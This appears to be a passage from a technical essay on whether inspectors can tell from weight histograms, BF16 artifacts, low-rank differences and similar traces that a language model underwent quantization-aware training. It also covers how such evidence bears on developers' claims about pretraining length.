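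Image networks like MobileNetV2 also have layers in which each output depends on very few weights. Nagel and colleagues found that oscillating weights disturbed these layers much more than layers with more weights per output, where the effects average out. Each output of a language model's linear layer sums contributions from hundreds or thousands of weights, so the training signal for any one weight may be weaker relative to the noise.

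The number format used during training can suppress clustering too. Xu and colleagues stored their latent weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. When an update is smaller than half the distance between neighbouring BF16 values, the stored weight doesn't change, so late in their runs the weights almost stopped crossing thresholds. When they repeated the runs with 32-bit latent weights, the crossings continued. At 4 and 8 bits, the crossing rate was close to or modestly above what an even histogram would produce, and it drifted upwards during training. They read this as a slight concentration near the thresholds, which Wenshøj and colleagues' account of oscillation would predict. The push towards thresholds seems to exist in language models too, but a short 4-bit repair may not last long enough for it to become obvious.

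Google's repair of Gemma 3 falls somewhere between these cases. It used fewer steps than Xu and colleagues' run, but probably far more text per step. Anyone could compare the histograms of the ordinary and QAT weights at Q4_0, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

### When a deviation means something

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is a common measure of how far a histogram is from even. The inspector compares the share of weights below each value of θ with the share expected in an even histogram, and takes the largest difference. If 5% of the weights are at the thresholds, half at each end, the distance is 0.025.

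For n independent samples, chance alone produces a distance above 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. With a billion weights, that limit is about 0.00004, and the stricter 1% limit is about 0.00005. A test this sensitive will reject almost any real model, because a perfectly even histogram is only an approximation. Trained weights also aren't independent samples, so these error rates don't apply to them.

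BF16 storage is one ordinary cause of unevenness. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0039 apart. In the earlier example, where the largest weight was 0.70 and the 4-bit step was 0.10, weights in the top cell can take only about 26 values. At 8 bits, the step is about 0.0055, so most cells in this range contain only one or two possible values. The histogram for large weights then has gaps and spikes caused only by the file format.

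Some of those spikes fall exactly on thresholds. Xu and colleagues found that about 0.1% to 0.2% of the weights in their BF16 checkpoint were exactly on a threshold before any QAT. One likely reason is that half the largest weight is always a threshold on their grid, at 3.5 steps for 4 bits and 63.5 steps for 8 bits. Halving a BF16 number gives another BF16 number, so a weight can easily have exactly that value.

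The weights that set the scales cause a larger deviation. If the scale puts each group's largest weight on the last grid value, that weight has θ = 0 by construction. In groups of 32, this applies to at least one weight in 32, or 3.1% of the model. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out all weights in the outermost cells, but that also distorts the histogram slightly. At 3 bits with λ = 0.75, this removes the weights more than 2.5 steps from zero, most of which would have been near a threshold.

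| Cause | Approximate distance from an even histogram |
|---|---|
| Chance, with a billion independent weights (5% limit) | 0.00004 |
| Leaving out the outermost cells at 3 bits, λ = 0.75 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% of weights exactly on a threshold | At least 0.0005 |
| A normal distribution with λ = 0.5 | 0.002 |
| One scale-setting weight in every 128 | 0.004 |
| One scale-setting weight in every 32 | 0.016 |
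| 5% of weights clustered at thresholds | 0.025 |

Only the last row involves QAT. Clustering as strong as in the image networks would be distinguishable from the effects of most ordinary causes, but the weak concentration in Xu and colleagues' runs might not be.

The inspector therefore needs ordinary and repaired reference models with similar architectures and the same storage format, and should compare the suspect model's distance with theirs. Setting a reliable limit takes many references. If none of 20 ordinary models exceeds a chosen limit, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The four Gemma 3 pairs would be a start, but they represent only one developer and one recipe.

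The inspector can also run a partial check using only the suspect model, by recomputing the histogram with steps a few per cent too large or too small. Unevenness caused by BF16 storage should look broadly similar on many nearby grids, while clustering from QAT should be strongest on the grid used in training.

### When the grid is unknown

All of this assumes that the inspector knows the target format. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) notes that different low-bit formats need different rounding functions, and using a slightly wrong one can hide the clustering completely.

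Suppose the inspector makes the same mistake as in the earlier conversion example, and puts the largest weight on 8 when the QAT grid had it on 7. A weight at the threshold of 3.5 steps is half as large as the largest weight, so on the inspector's grid it is at exactly 4, the centre of a cell. The other positive thresholds move by different amounts:

| Threshold on the training grid | Same weight on the inspector's grid | θ measured by the inspector |
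|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| 1.5 | 1.71 | −0.29 |
| 2.5 | 2.86 | −0.14 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 5.14 | 0.14 |
| 5.5 | 6.29 | 0.29 |
| 6.5 | 7.43 | 0.43 |

The clusters spread out across the cell at equal distances, and much of the pattern disappears from the combined histogram.

A grid without a zero value causes another kind of error. For 2-bit weights, Liu and colleagues use the levels −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the thresholds are at −1, 0 and 1. An inspector who assumed whole-number levels with the same step would mistake these thresholds for the centres of cells. If weights were clustered there, the inspector might conclude that the developer had pulled them away from the thresholds.

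Many developers also train the scales together with the weights, so the inspector can't calculate a scale from the largest weight in its group. The inspector could try a range of step sizes s and look for the one with the strongest clustering, but small groups contain too little information. In a group of 32 weights with no clustering, the average of cos(2πw/s) typically differs from zero by about 0.125 by chance. If 5% of the weights were at thresholds, the average would shift by only 0.05. With 4,096 weights sharing a scale, the chance variation drops to about 0.011, and the shift becomes detectable. A search over thousands of step sizes would also find some strong patterns by chance, so the inspector would have to run the same search on the reference models.

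Learned scales can also blur the clusters. Gupta and Asthana found that the scales in the YOLO5-n training run were still fluctuating at the end, so the thresholds moved while the weights were collecting around them. The peaks in that network were strong enough to remain visible, but weaker peaks might disappear.

### Clustering without QAT, and QAT without clustering

Wenshøj and colleagues' oscillation penalty makes weights cluster even though the forward pass uses unrounded weights. In the first layer of ResNet-18, increasing the penalty strengthened the clustering, and ordinary training without the penalty didn't produce it. A developer who used this method would have prepared the model for rounding without using QAT in the usual sense. An inspector who found the clusters could correctly conclude that the developer had adapted the model to rounding, but would be wrong to accuse them of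 lying if they denied using QAT.

Clustering can also be left over from another developer's QAT, since some of the pattern may survive a short fine-tune of their checkpoint. The histogram doesn't show when the QAT was done or who did it.

The opposite error is probably more common, because developers can suppress oscillation just to make a model more accurate, for instance by freezing or damping weights as Nagel and colleagues did. Yang and Aamodt's method reshapes each weight matrix after every update to make its histogram match a normal distribution. It removed the spikes at the thresholds and lowered perplexity by 2.5 on average, and it added about 4% to training time.

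Some of these methods may leave other patterns. Yang and Aamodt show that the periodic moves towards the grid in *WinQ* also suppress oscillation. A 40% move reduces every θ by 40%, so right afterwards no weight within the grid's range has a θ beyond ±0.3. If training stopped soon after such a move, the histogram would have almost empty bands next to the thresholds, and these would be as suspicious as a heap. A weight matrix that fits a normal distribution almost perfectly would also be unusual, because ordinary pretrained weights fit one only roughly. An inspector should look for any departure from the reference models, not just for clusters at the thresholds. An ordinary-looking histogram is still weak evidence that the developer did not use QAT.

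### Other traces

If somebody converts a packed 4-bit file back to 16 bits, each group of weights contains at most 16 distinct values. A group of 128 weights in an ordinary 16-bit model usually contains many more. Having so few values is a very reliable sign that someone rounded the weights, but PTQ leaves the same sign, so it can't distinguish a repaired model from one that the developer only rounded.

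An inspector who has the base model's weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights. If the developer merged a LoRA adapter into the model, the difference has low rank. With a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, for example, every row of the difference is a combination of the same 16 rows, apart from small errors from 16-bit storage. If the repair trained all the weights instead, the difference would normally need far more than 16 such rows. But ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, with no simulated rounding, also leaves a low-rank difference, so the low rank is evidence of an adapter but not of QAT.

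The largest weights might provide a more specific sign. In the common form of QAT, a weight beyond the end of the grid gets no gradient. Liu and colleagues train the scale, which lets the grid leave out some extreme weights and is most useful below 4 bits. Without weight decay, the weights that stayed outside the grid should be identical to those in the base model, while the smaller ones have changed. But ordinary BF16 fine-tuning can produce a similar pattern. Large BF16 numbers are further apart than small ones, so small updates are more likely to be rounded away when the weight is large. For a weight of 0.70, any update smaller than about 0.002 leaves the stored value unchanged.

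Comparisons with a base model have a more basic limitation, because an inspector who has the original 16-bit weights can measure their gap directly. Such comparisons are mainly useful when the developer started from another organisation's public model, in which case that organisation did most of the pretraining in question.

No published study appears to have tested whether anyone can tell QAT models from ordinary ones by their weights alone, or reported how often such a test would miss a repaired language model or flag an ordinary one. Researchers have studied clustering to make training more accurate, and their histograms come from models whose history they already knew.

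### What a trace is evidence of

Even a perfect test for QAT would not measure the length of pretraining. An ordinary model's histogram is even whether it was pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens or 15 trillion, as long as its weights are spread over several grid steps. Any clustering that QAT adds depends on the grid, the learning rate and the length of the QAT run. Liu and colleagues' figures for how far the weights moved also vary with the bit width. None of the experiments above compared the traces in models with different pretraining lengths, but there is no obvious reason to expect the traces to reveal pretraining length.

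The developer's motive is harder still to infer, because honest developers use QAT too. Suppose that one developer in 100 understates its pretraining and always uses QAT to hide it, and that the inspector's test for QAT never makes a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer whose model shows the trace is hiding something depends on how many honest developers use QAT:

- If 5% of them do, it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%.
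- If 40% of them do, it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.40), or about 2.5%.

These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is general. Most open models still rely on PTQ, so today's situation may be closer to the first line. However, a model should be compared with similar models. Small models trained on very many tokens degrade the most when their weights are rounded and often run on phones, so their developers have the best innocent reasons to use QAT. These are also the models whose training length an inspector would most want to check.

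A trace is more useful for testing a specific claim. If a developer says it released the weights unchanged after pretraining, but an inspector finds them strongly clustered on a standard 4-bit grid, the claim is probably false. Even without such a claim, the trace is a good reason to distrust a small gap at 4-bit precision and to ask for the 16-bit weights from before the repair.
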